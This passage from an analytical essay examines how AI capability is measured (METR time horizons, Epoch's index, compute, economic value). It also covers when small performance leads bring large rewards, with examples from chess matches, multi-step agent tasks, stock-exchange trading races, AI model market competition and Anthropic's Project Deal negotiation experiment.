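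| Doublings of the horizon | 9.2 | 1.3 |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is unusually high and uncertain, but Lewis's argument doesn't depend on it. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all earlier progress combined, on both the 50% and the 80% horizon. This happens with any quantity that keeps doubling. If horizons double every six months, the most recent seven months always add more minutes than all the time before them. Changing the starting point or multiplying every horizon by a constant doesn't affect this comparison.

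Lewis thinks the exponential growth comes largely from how people's working times vary. The times people take on tests tend to spread out by multiples instead of fixed amounts, and he proposes that

time taken = 10^(difficulty − ability)

For a person of ability 1, a task of difficulty 3 takes 100 minutes and a task of difficulty 4 takes 1,000. For a person of ability 2, the same tasks take 10 and 100 minutes. If an AI masters tasks one unit more difficult each year, its horizon grows tenfold a year, because each year's new tasks take people ten times as long. Capability in this sense rises in a straight line, and the logarithm of the horizon measures it.

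The raw scores fit this account. Lewis calculates that the horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percentage points on METR's tasks. An agent that completes 70% of the tasks therefore has a horizon about ten times as long as one that completes 50%. Few people would say that a programmer who solved 70% of the problems on a test was ten times as capable as one who solved half of them.

One can accept this equation and still prefer to measure capability in hours. Employers pay for time, so taking over a ten-day task may well be worth ten times as much as taking over a one-day task. Vaintrob counts time horizons among the more natural units because they estimate a quantity in the world instead of a score on a collection of questions (Vaintrob mentions being friends with one of the people who worked on them). One reader of Lewis's essay replied that the Epoch index and the time horizon express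 the same progress in different units, just as steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in strength. Lewis agrees that the two graphs show much the same picture, but objects to choosing one and concluding that AI itself is improving steadily or exponentially.

Successive doublings of an AI system's time horizon may not represent equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly with that logarithm outside this range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

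### Whose hours, and under what conditions?

A two-hour task is one that takes a particular group of people two hours. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside testers on tasks taken from METR's code. If the engineers had set the human times, those tasks would have counted as about a tenth as long.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people moved every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimated, every horizon is 2.3 times too short, but the growth rate is still correct. The doubling time could be wrong if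 the people who tried the harder tasks were more skilled than those who tried the easier ones, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

Growth in the horizon is therefore better established than its value on any date. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 figures, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. These ratios are legitimate if they refer to the length of METR's tasks, but showing that anything else about the models was growing tenfold would take a further argument. The figures also depend on METR's choice of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new collection that month, their horizons changed somewhat, though mostly within the earlier margins of error.

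Removing a model's written reasoning changes the result far more. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out intermediate steps. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and horizons measured this way had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. GPT-5.5 clearly has no single time horizon, although these figures are not directly comparable with METR's because the questions were different.

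Time horizons also appear shorter on ordinary research work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those estimated at four to eight hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so difficulty depended on more than how long a task would take a person. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. That criticism applies to anyone who uses METR's hours as a forecast for all work, but it does not show that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly.

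### Bits, computation and money

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed measuring *optimisation power* in bits. The number of bits is the number of times the set of all possible outcomes must be halved to reach the fraction that are at least as good for the agent as the one it achieved. If only one outcome in 1,024 is as good, the agent has achieved 10 bits of optimisation. At 20 bits, the fraction is about one in a million. Zero bits means that every possible outcome was at least as good.

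Bits have a true zero and can be added, but they measure how rare a result is, not how difficult it was to get. The product of two ten-digit numbers can have up to 20 digits, so a pocket calculator that displays the right answer has picked one possibility out of 10^20, which is about 66 bits. A grandmaster who finds the only good move among 32 has achieved only 5 bits. The number of bits also depends on how one lists the outcomes. A short poem gets far more bits if every arrangement of ink on a page counts as a separate outcome than if the list contains only possible English sentences.

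Computation is easier to count. A 2023 essay on the blog Windows on Theory compares it to a currency. Dollars measure wealth well within one place and time but less well across countries or centuries. The essay argues that the number of arithmetic operations used in training is likewise a good "local" unit for models with the same architecture and training methods, but does not claim that it works for comparing such a model with an elephant.

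Computation measures what goes into a model. It can meaningfully be doubled, but doubling it doesn't necessarily make the model twice as capable. If a new training method needs a tenth of the computation to match an old model, the method is ten times as efficient. Lewis notes that we still can't tell from this how much better a model the method would produce with the original amount of computation.

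Money measures an agent's output, or at least the output people expect from it. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad because they concern something people already care about. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Computing power and staff are real quantities with true zeros, but survey answers are weaker evidence than an actual sacrifice.

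A price also depends on the alternatives. If a competitor gave away an equally good agent, OpenAI's researchers would pay almost nothing to keep theirs, although its capability would be the same. Willingness to pay therefore measures what an agent is worth to a particular buyer in particular circumstances. Economic trends can also be as misleading as any others when extrapolated. Another reader of Lewis's essay calculated that if Anthropic's revenue stayed on its current trend, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

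Economic value does not rise with time horizons in any simple way. Lewis points out that horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found that AI's effect on their productivity ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

### Which claims each scale supports

| Scale | Order | Size of a gap | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage on a benchmark | Usually | In correct answers only | In correct answers only |
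| Elo rating | Yes, unless results form cycles | Yes, for chances of winning that game | No |
| Bradley-Terry strength | Yes, unless results form cycles | Only after taking logarithms | Yes, for odds of winning that game |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes, for models that are not too close | Only if the assumed curve is right | No |
| METR's time horizon | Yes, when the margins of error are small enough | In hours of human work, but not in capability | In hours of human work on similar tasks |
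| Bits of optimisation | Within one list of outcomes | Yes, for the rarity of the result | Yes, for the rarity of the result |
| Computation | Roughly, among models trained in the same way | In computation used | In computation used |
| Willingness to pay | For one buyer at one time | In value to that buyer | In value to that buyer |

Each "yes" holds for a particular quantity, and unqualified "capability" is not one of those quantities. A chess player can be twice as strong as another, and an agent can have a horizon twice as long or be worth twice as much to a customer. By METR's central estimates, Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks about 2.5 times as long as Opus 4.5 could at the same success rate, but nobody has shown that it was 2.5 times as capable.

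## When does a small difference in performance decide the outcome?

According to steps 4 and 5 of the argument from complexity, a slightly better performance earns a slightly larger reward, and slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences. If the first maze-solver to arrive eats all the food, step 4 looks plainly false, since a solver that is one second faster gets everything. Gwern gives similar examples, such as a horse that wins a race by a fraction of a second.

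But a lead of one second guarantees the food only if each solver takes the same time on every run. Suppose luck makes each solver's time vary with a standard deviation of one minute, so that about two-thirds of its runs fall within a minute of its average. A solver that is one second faster on average then arrives first in 50.5% of races, only half a percentage point more than if the two were equally fast. One that is a minute faster arrives first in 76%, and one that is 17 minutes faster practically always does. So step 4 can hold on average even when the winner of each race takes everything, provided that the variation due to luck is large compared with the lead.

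### Many games, one prize

Luck matters less when a prize depends on many games. Suppose A beats B in 55% of games, there are no draws, and no game's result affects another's. A then wins a 101-game match about 84% of the time.

| A's chance in each game | Match of 11 games | Match of 101 games | Match of 1,001 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Almost 100% |

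If player A wins each game with probability p, A's average lead after n games is n(2p − 1), while the typical effect of luck grows only in proportion to √n. For nearly equal players, A's chance of winning the match therefore depends on (2p − 1)√n. If A's advantage per game, 2p − 1, is halved, A needs four times as many games to have the same chance of winning the match.

Playing more games makes it more certain which player is better without improving that player. If the winner of each game gets one crumb, A collects about 551 crumbs from 1,001 games and B about 450, the same 55% to 45% split as before. A's 99.9% chance of winning the match matters only if the match winner gets something that the loser does not.

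Gwern applies this reasoning to Komodo and Magnus Carlsen, treating Komodo's expected score of 0.94 as its chance of winning each game. If Komodo won 94% of the games and lost the rest, its chance of winning at least three games out of five would be

10 × 0.94³ × 0.06² + 5 × 0.94⁴ × 0.06 + 0.94⁵ = 0.998

where the three terms are the chances of winning exactly three, four and five games. Gwern's figure of 99.8% is therefore correct for a game without draws.

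If Komodo instead reached the same expected score with 88% wins and 12% draws, it would fail to win the match only if all five games were draws. The chance of that is 0.12⁵, or about 1 in 40,000. Without draws, Komodo would lose about 1 match in 500. For a given expected score, more draws and fewer losses make the results less variable, which helps the stronger player.

The calculation also assumes that Komodo has the same chance in every game. Carlsen might tire and play worse in later games, or find a weakness in the program and exploit it repeatedly. The 0.94 is uncertain too, because Komodo's rating comes from games against other programs and Carlsen's from games against people.

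### Chains in which every step has to succeed

A long task can magnify a small difference even without a rival. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't repair a mistake. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the length of chain that the agent completes with probability s:

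n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Chain completed about half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |

Going from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate and so doubles the length of the chain. The same half-point gain barely helps a poor agent, since going from 50% to 50.5% lengthens the chain only from 1 step to 1.01.

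The benefit also depends on the length of the task. On a five-step task, an agent with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 95% of the time and one with 99.5% accuracy succeeds 98% of the time. On a 100-step task, their success rates are 37% and 61%. On a 1,000-step task, both nearly always fail.

Gwern suggests that careers may work in a similar way, with scientific output depending on the product of motivation, intelligence and creativity. A scientist who is 10% better on all three would produce 33% more, and one who is 10% better on ten such factors would produce 159% more. A 10% advantage on just one factor would raise output by only 10%.

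Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models can carry out a long plan that they are given. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts.

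The models also became less accurate as the task went on, which a constant error rate would not produce. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. Models made more mistakes on turn 100 when more of the earlier answers were wrong, and larger models did too. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning never referred back to those answers.

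In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The best two models, both from 2025, were GPT-5, with 2,176 words, and Claude 4 Sonnet, with 432. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per word, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would explain a fivefold difference in length. The test repeats one simple operation, and Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

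### Does an agent have a half-life?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the idea of a chain to METR's time horizons. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, as a radioactive material decays over time, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes day-long tasks half the time will complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time.

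Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were only a sixth to a quarter of 50% horizons, so success fell off somewhat sooner than the model predicts.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used the curve

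P(success) = e^(−(t/c)^k)

where t is the length of the task and c sets the scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and the figure for people was about 0.37.

The choice of curve matters a great deal to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, whereas k = 0.6 gives 37 seconds. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the new one, but Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher than the new one does. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

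The failure rate can appear to fall over time because tasks differ in difficulty, so a falling curve doesn't show that an agent becomes safer once it has survived the first hour. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 minutes. Going from 10-minute tasks to 20-minute tasks cuts the overall success rate by 22%. Going from 100 minutes to 110 cuts it by only 7%, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks of that length. Ord mentioned the possibility of such an effect in a footnote in 2025.

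Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's success curves alone cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during each task, and proposes a test that uses repeated runs. If the rate is constant within each task, the agent should succeed twice in a row on a 30-minute task as often as it succeeds once on a 60-minute task. If the rate falls during a task, the agent should succeed on the single long run more often than on both short runs, and if the rate rises, less often.

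In METR's data, no model gave clear evidence of a falling rate. Results for the five leading models in an older release suggested a rising one. In a newer release, results for nine of ten leading models also suggested a rising rate across all the tasks, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. Even a clear result could instead mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. The test also assumes that long tasks contain the same mix of easy and hard cases as short ones. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, so it needs independent checking.

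### Do errors strike independently?

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether errors are independent, using jobs that require an agent to call online services, for example to renew an expired login and fetch a reading. Nineteen models did the jobs separately and in chains of up to 20. Given the models' success rates on separate jobs, 41% of the 20-job chains would be expected to succeed if errors were independent, but 74% did.

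Part of this gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final answer and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. A chain could therefore pass even if some intermediate jobs weren't done correctly, and successful runs typically made 14 calls for a chain of 20 jobs. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that can handle the early jobs in one simulated company's system can usually handle the later ones, so failures cluster in particular systems instead of being spread randomly across chains.

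Errors cluster within runs too. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Some of this may be because certain tasks are hard throughout, but much of it seems to be one mistake causing the next.

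At the same average accuracy, a flawless run is more likely when errors cluster. Suppose 5% of all steps are wrong, and an error makes the next step 12 times as likely to be wrong. Then only 3.2% of the steps that follow a correct one are wrong, so an agent that has just taken a correct step has a 52% chance of getting the next 20 right. If errors were independent, the chance would be 36%.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' sample, they still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that pⁿ leaves out recovery and that dependence between steps can put the true success rate well above or below pⁿ. An agent that promptly notices and repairs half of its mistakes can complete the same chains as one that makes half as many. Better checking can therefore lengthen the chains an agent completes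 as much as better accuracy does, but a comparison of accuracy per step would not measure this improvement.

### Prizes that depend on rank

In 1981 the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen studied firms that pay workers by rank, for example by promoting whoever does best. Under this system, a narrow win earns as much as a wide one. Firms may prefer to pay this way because it is often easier to see which of two workers did better than to measure how much each produced.

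Suppose two equally good salespeople compete for a bonus of £10,000, and luck makes the difference between their sales vary with a standard deviation of 20. One extra sale raises a salesperson's chance of winning by about two percentage points, so it is worth £200 on average. If the standard deviation is only 5, the same sale is worth £800. A firm whose results depend heavily on luck must therefore offer a bigger bonus to get the same effort. A salesperson who wins by one sale still receives the full £10,000, so anyone who looks only at the result will overestimate what one more sale was worth beforehand.

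Rosen's "The Economics of Superstars", also from 1981, explains how small differences in talent can lead to large differences in income without anyone setting a prize. Ten mediocre singers do not add up to one outstanding singer, so listeners prefer the best even if the difference is slight. A singer who performs live can fill only one hall a night, which leaves audiences for the others. A recording can reach every listener at little extra cost, so the best singer can take most of the market without being any more talented than before.

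Economists often describe a contest with a formula associated with Gordon Tullock. If two rivals have performance x and y, the first wins with probability

x^r / (x^r + y^r)

where r measures how strongly the contest favours the better performer. At r = 0 the result is a coin toss. At r = 1 it is the Bradley-Terry formula, with performance in place of strength. As r grows without limit, any lead becomes certain to win.

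| Value of r | Chance of winning with a 1% advantage | Chance of winning with a 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 52% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |
| 50 | 62% | 99% |

Repetition makes a small advantage more decisive. With r = 1, a rival with a 10% advantage wins 52.4% of single games but about 68% of 101-game matches. To win 68% of single games with the same advantage, the rival would need r to be about 8. The value of r therefore depends on the rules and the role of luck as well as on the rivals' task.

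Steeper contests can also lead rivals to spend more. Suppose two equal rivals spend x and y on a contest for £100, and the first wins with probability x^r / (x^r + y^r). At r = 1, each does best to spend £25. At r = 2, each spends £50, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. An agent that wins such a contest may gain little after costs.

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from Albert Einstein's career that small improvements in ability can bring very large gains near the top of the human range. It claims that Einstein was only slightly better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, yet achieved far more. One reader replied that Einstein made so many discoveries because he was ahead of everyone else, and that this is almost no evidence of what intelligence can do in absolute terms. The reply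 is persuasive, since the first person to find a theory gets nearly all the credit. The post also gives no way to show that Einstein's lead in ability was small, which its argument requires.

A small improvement can bring a large reward, even without any ranking, if profit is a small difference between large revenue and large costs. Gwern mentions shipping companies, which keep only a few percent of their revenue. A company with revenue of £100 million and costs of £97 million makes £3 million. If better planning cuts its costs by 1%, its profit rises by almost a third. If its rivals make the same saving and cut their prices, most of the gain goes to customers.

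### A growing lead

A steep prize rewards an agent for being ahead on one occasion, whereas with compounding, the reward from one round improves performance in the next. Gwern's objection to step 5 depends on compounding. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has 10% more money after 10 years and 59% more after 50, without having to beat anyone.

This investor pulls ahead because of a higher growth rate, not a larger starting sum. If two funds both earn 7% and one starts 10% larger, it will always be 10% larger. Its percentage lead can widen only if being larger raises its growth rate. Suppose two maze-solvers use food to gain speed and speed to get more food, and A starts 10% faster than B.

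| Growth in speed per day is proportional to | A's lead when B is five times as fast as at the start |
|---|---|
| The square root of speed | 4% |
| Speed | 10% |
| The square of speed | 83% |

Step 5 therefore holds for the first row, where the lead fades, but not for the third, where the lead grows quickly. Compound interest belongs to the middle row, so it cannot show that a head start will grow.

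Compounding can also produce a large gap between solvers of equal ability. Suppose two solvers start with one crumb each, and each new crumb goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the crumbs so far. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. After a long time, every split of the crumbs is equally likely, so half of the time one solver will have at least three times as many as the other.

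### Where a small lead changes little

Draws can help the weaker player because they leave fewer games to decide the match. Suppose 80% of games are draws and the stronger player, A, wins 55% of the rest. Over 101 games, A wins the match about 63% of the time, loses 29% of the time and ties 8% of the time. Without draws, A would win 84% of such matches. Draws helped the stronger player in the Komodo example because the expected score stayed at 0.94, but here they reduce A's expected score from 0.55 to 0.51.

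When an outcome depends on a pass mark, small differences in performance matter only near the mark. Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 60, and luck makes a candidate's score vary with a standard deviation of five points. Raising the candidate's average from 60 to 61 increases the chance of passing from 50% to 58%. Raising it from 75 to 76 increases the chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. As with the stronger candidate, a small difference in performance matters little to the two solvers that both leave the maze before nightfall, since they receive the same portion.

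Retries have a similar effect. On the tests by Wan and colleagues, the 19 models solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts, but between 42% and 86% in all five. The models are therefore much alike for someone who can check the results and keep the best one, but differ much more for someone whose agent makes payments that can't be reversed.

Rewards can also grow more slowly than performance. If a worm's number of offspring rises with the square root of its food, 10% more food brings only about 5% more offspring. Gwern argues that diminishing returns can still have enormous consequences. People have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as cats, and they control the planet even though each added neuron may have brought less than the one before. But a 113-fold difference is large, so the example shows only that a large advantage can outweigh diminishing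 returns.

If rivals can share the prize, the better one gets more of it but not all. When two solvers divide food in proportion to their speed, one that is 10% faster gets 52.4% of it. In a contest with r = 1, the same solver would win all the food 52.4% of the time, so it would get the same amount on average. Sharing still matters to the slower solver, because it always gets some food that way, whereas in the contest it gets none more than half the time.

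Rivals may also catch up. If a follower closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month by copying the leader, the gap halves in about seven months. Catching up can end an income that depends on staying ahead, although it can't undo a prize the leader has already won. A company that earns an extra £1 million a month while its product is the best gains £3 million if a rival needs three months to match it, and £60 million if the rival needs five years.

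## Do real competitions and markets reward small leads so steeply?

Traders on stock exchanges race each other much like the worms racing for a single heap of food. Suppose the price of a contract on American shares jumps in Chicago. For a moment, traders elsewhere still have offers open at the old prices. Other traders hurry to accept those offers, while the traders who made them hurry to cancel. An exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so a trader who is a few millionths of a second too late usually gets nothing.

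### Races on the London Stock Exchange

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange. The messages covered the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. Ordinary market records leave out traders who arrived too late, because a failed order changes nothing. The exchange's messages include the failure notices sent to these traders, so they can be used to identify the losers as well as the winners.

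Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants competed for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to arrive too close together for the second to be a response to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message, and the fastest traders needed another 29 to react to the result. The maximum gap was therefore usually around 200 microseconds, and never more than 500. For a typical share among the hundred largest companies, coincidence would produce no more than three or four such clusters a day, but the study found 537, or about one race a minute.

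The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. The races in one of these shares lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the value traded. The average prize was about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner was losing money on the trade one second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes add up to about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion worldwide.

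| Firms, ranked by races won | Share of races won | Share of races in which the firm was the first loser |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21% | 18% |
| Second | 18% | 27% |
| Third | 15% | 19% |
| Next three together | 28% | 22% |
| All others | 18% | 15% |

Each race had a steep reward, but the most successful firm lost nearly as often as it won. If its wins were worth the average amount, it made about £22,000 a day from shares in the hundred largest companies on this exchange, before paying for its equipment. Slower traders did worse. Firms outside the top six made 58%, by value, of the offers that racers accepted, but won only 18% of the races.

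A lead of ten microseconds matters on the exchange partly because random delays inside the exchange's computers put the later message first in only about 4% of races. The exchange's rules matter even more. If the exchange collected the orders that arrived during a short interval and processed them together, arriving ten microseconds earlier would usually bring no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races with a rule like this would cut the market's cost of trading by 17%.

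### How long does an AI model stay ahead?

One AI model can serve millions of people, much as one recording can reach every listener, so the best model might take most of the market even though no rule gives it every customer. How much that would be worth depends partly on how long its lead lasts.

OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first on Epoch AI's index of model capability for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then held first place between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

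Seven weeks is a poor estimate of how long a company stays ahead, because these figures are for individual models and a company can replace its own leader. OpenAI's o1-mini held first place for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI's scores also imply that OpenAI kept first place from December 2025 to June 2026 by releasing one model after another.

However, some of these leads were too small to be reliable. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models, and OpenAI's scored 0.3 points higher. In an earlier edition of the scores, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead for two weeks from 19 February, but in the later edition it never led.

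*Open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. From January to May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The average gap in the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is four months if an open model only has to come within the margin of error of the closed one, and six months if it has to score higher.

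The true lag may be longer still. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models.

### Does the best model get most of the use?

If customers chose models only by capability, most would switch whenever the leader changed. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked for such switching on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. Use of a new model typically rose quickly and then levelled off within weeks. Some releases mainly took users from competing models, while others mainly brought in new users. Many apps used several models at once.

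Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, added data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They found frequent turnover among the leading models and the companies that make them, and no single model led in every kind of use. The share of firms using more than one model had risen, but most firms still did most of their work with one. Demirer and colleagues think this pattern better fits firms trying out alternatives than firms permanently relying on several models. Different firms choose different models, so one model may win most of a firm's business without winning most of the market.

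OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most, since the service exists to make switching easy. But in the survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% of 170 active users of AI chat assistants used two or more, and 53% used three or more. ChatGPT had the most users, but only 9% of them had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 31% of Claude's users. The respondents knew more about technology than most people, and someone who uses three assistants may still use one of them for nearly everything.

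Use can be concentrated even among models that anyone can download. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined requests for 16 families of open-weight models that companies run for customers. The top five families received 87% of the requests, whereas an equal split would have given them 31%. Older versions stayed in use alongside newer ones. One likely reason is that developers had already built them into their products, in which case some models kept their users without being the best available. However, a snapshot of demand cannot show why anyone chose a model.

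Prices are a stricter test of how much customers value a lead. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet open models never reached 30% of the tokens customers used, according to a passage from their paper quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. With 30% of the tokens at a tenth of the price, open models would receive only about 4% of the money, so spending would be much more concentrated on closed models than token use.

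A small lead in measured capability cannot explain this difference in price, because the models being compared have equal scores. Customers may be paying for reliability, speed or abilities that public tests miss, or they may not have switched yet. A company can earn far more than a rival whose model scores the same, so its revenue is weak evidence that its model is better.

Some customers have good reason to pay much more for a slightly better model. Suppose an expensive model fails at 4% of tasks and a cheap one at 5%, and the expensive one costs 10 pence more per task. If a failure costs the customer £1, the better model saves only a penny per task on average, so the cheap one is the better buy. If a failure costs £100, the better model saves £1 per task, which is well above the extra 10 pence. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes an economic model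 that predicts customers with little at stake will move to cheap open models, while those with a lot at stake will stay with premium ones.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, found very high use of both expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic and cheap models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen. Across all models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimate is that a 10% price cut increases use by slightly more than 10%. Both figures may be right, because a trend across models mixes the effects of price and quality. Cheaper models are often worse, so the trend can make customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

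High prices for a given level of capability have not lasted long. The cost of using a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by about 90% in 16 months, according to the Toulouse School of Economics. A later version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, reports that the price of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold overall. A company that is ahead can therefore charge a premium, but it has to keep improving its models to go on charging it.

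### When agents bargain with each other

A customer can use two models for different jobs, but in a negotiation over price, one side's gain is the other side's loss. A better bargaining agent might therefore take most of the benefit from every deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) makes this testable by having language models negotiate the prices of real consumer products, with one as buyer and the other as seller.

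Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried it with people's own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each had a budget of $100. Claude agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without human intervention.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. The employees did not know which market was real or how the four differed until they had completed a survey about the results.

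| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Probability of a difference this large if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 0.378 |

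The average item sold for about $20, so Opus improved the price by roughly 12% to 13%. Some differences were much larger. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The extra deals also matter, since participants averaged only between five and six deals in each market.

Opus had more than a tiny lead over Haiku. It scores about seven points higher on Epoch AI's index, nearly as large a gap as the best closed models had over the best open ones in early 2026. Opus got its users more deals and prices that were about an eighth better, but Haiku's users still bought and sold things. The reward for the better agent was substantial, but much less steep than on the stock exchange, where the loser of a race usually gets nothing.

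The model mattered more than the instructions people gave it. Agents told to bargain aggressively got about $6 more for the items they sold, but their owners had asked for about $26 more. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no clear benefit from aggressive instructions.

The effect on prices may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to deal with. If Opus was better at finding promising buyers and sellers, part of the price difference would come from that choice rather than better bargaining. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, and some wanted their agents to be nice. Companies trying to maximize profit might exploit a weaker agent more thoroughly. Anthropic does say that its results resemble those of *The Automated but Risky Game* on how a model's size affects its negotiating ability.

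The people with weaker agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, this is consistent with either a mild preference for Opus or no preference, so it does not show that nobody could tell the difference.

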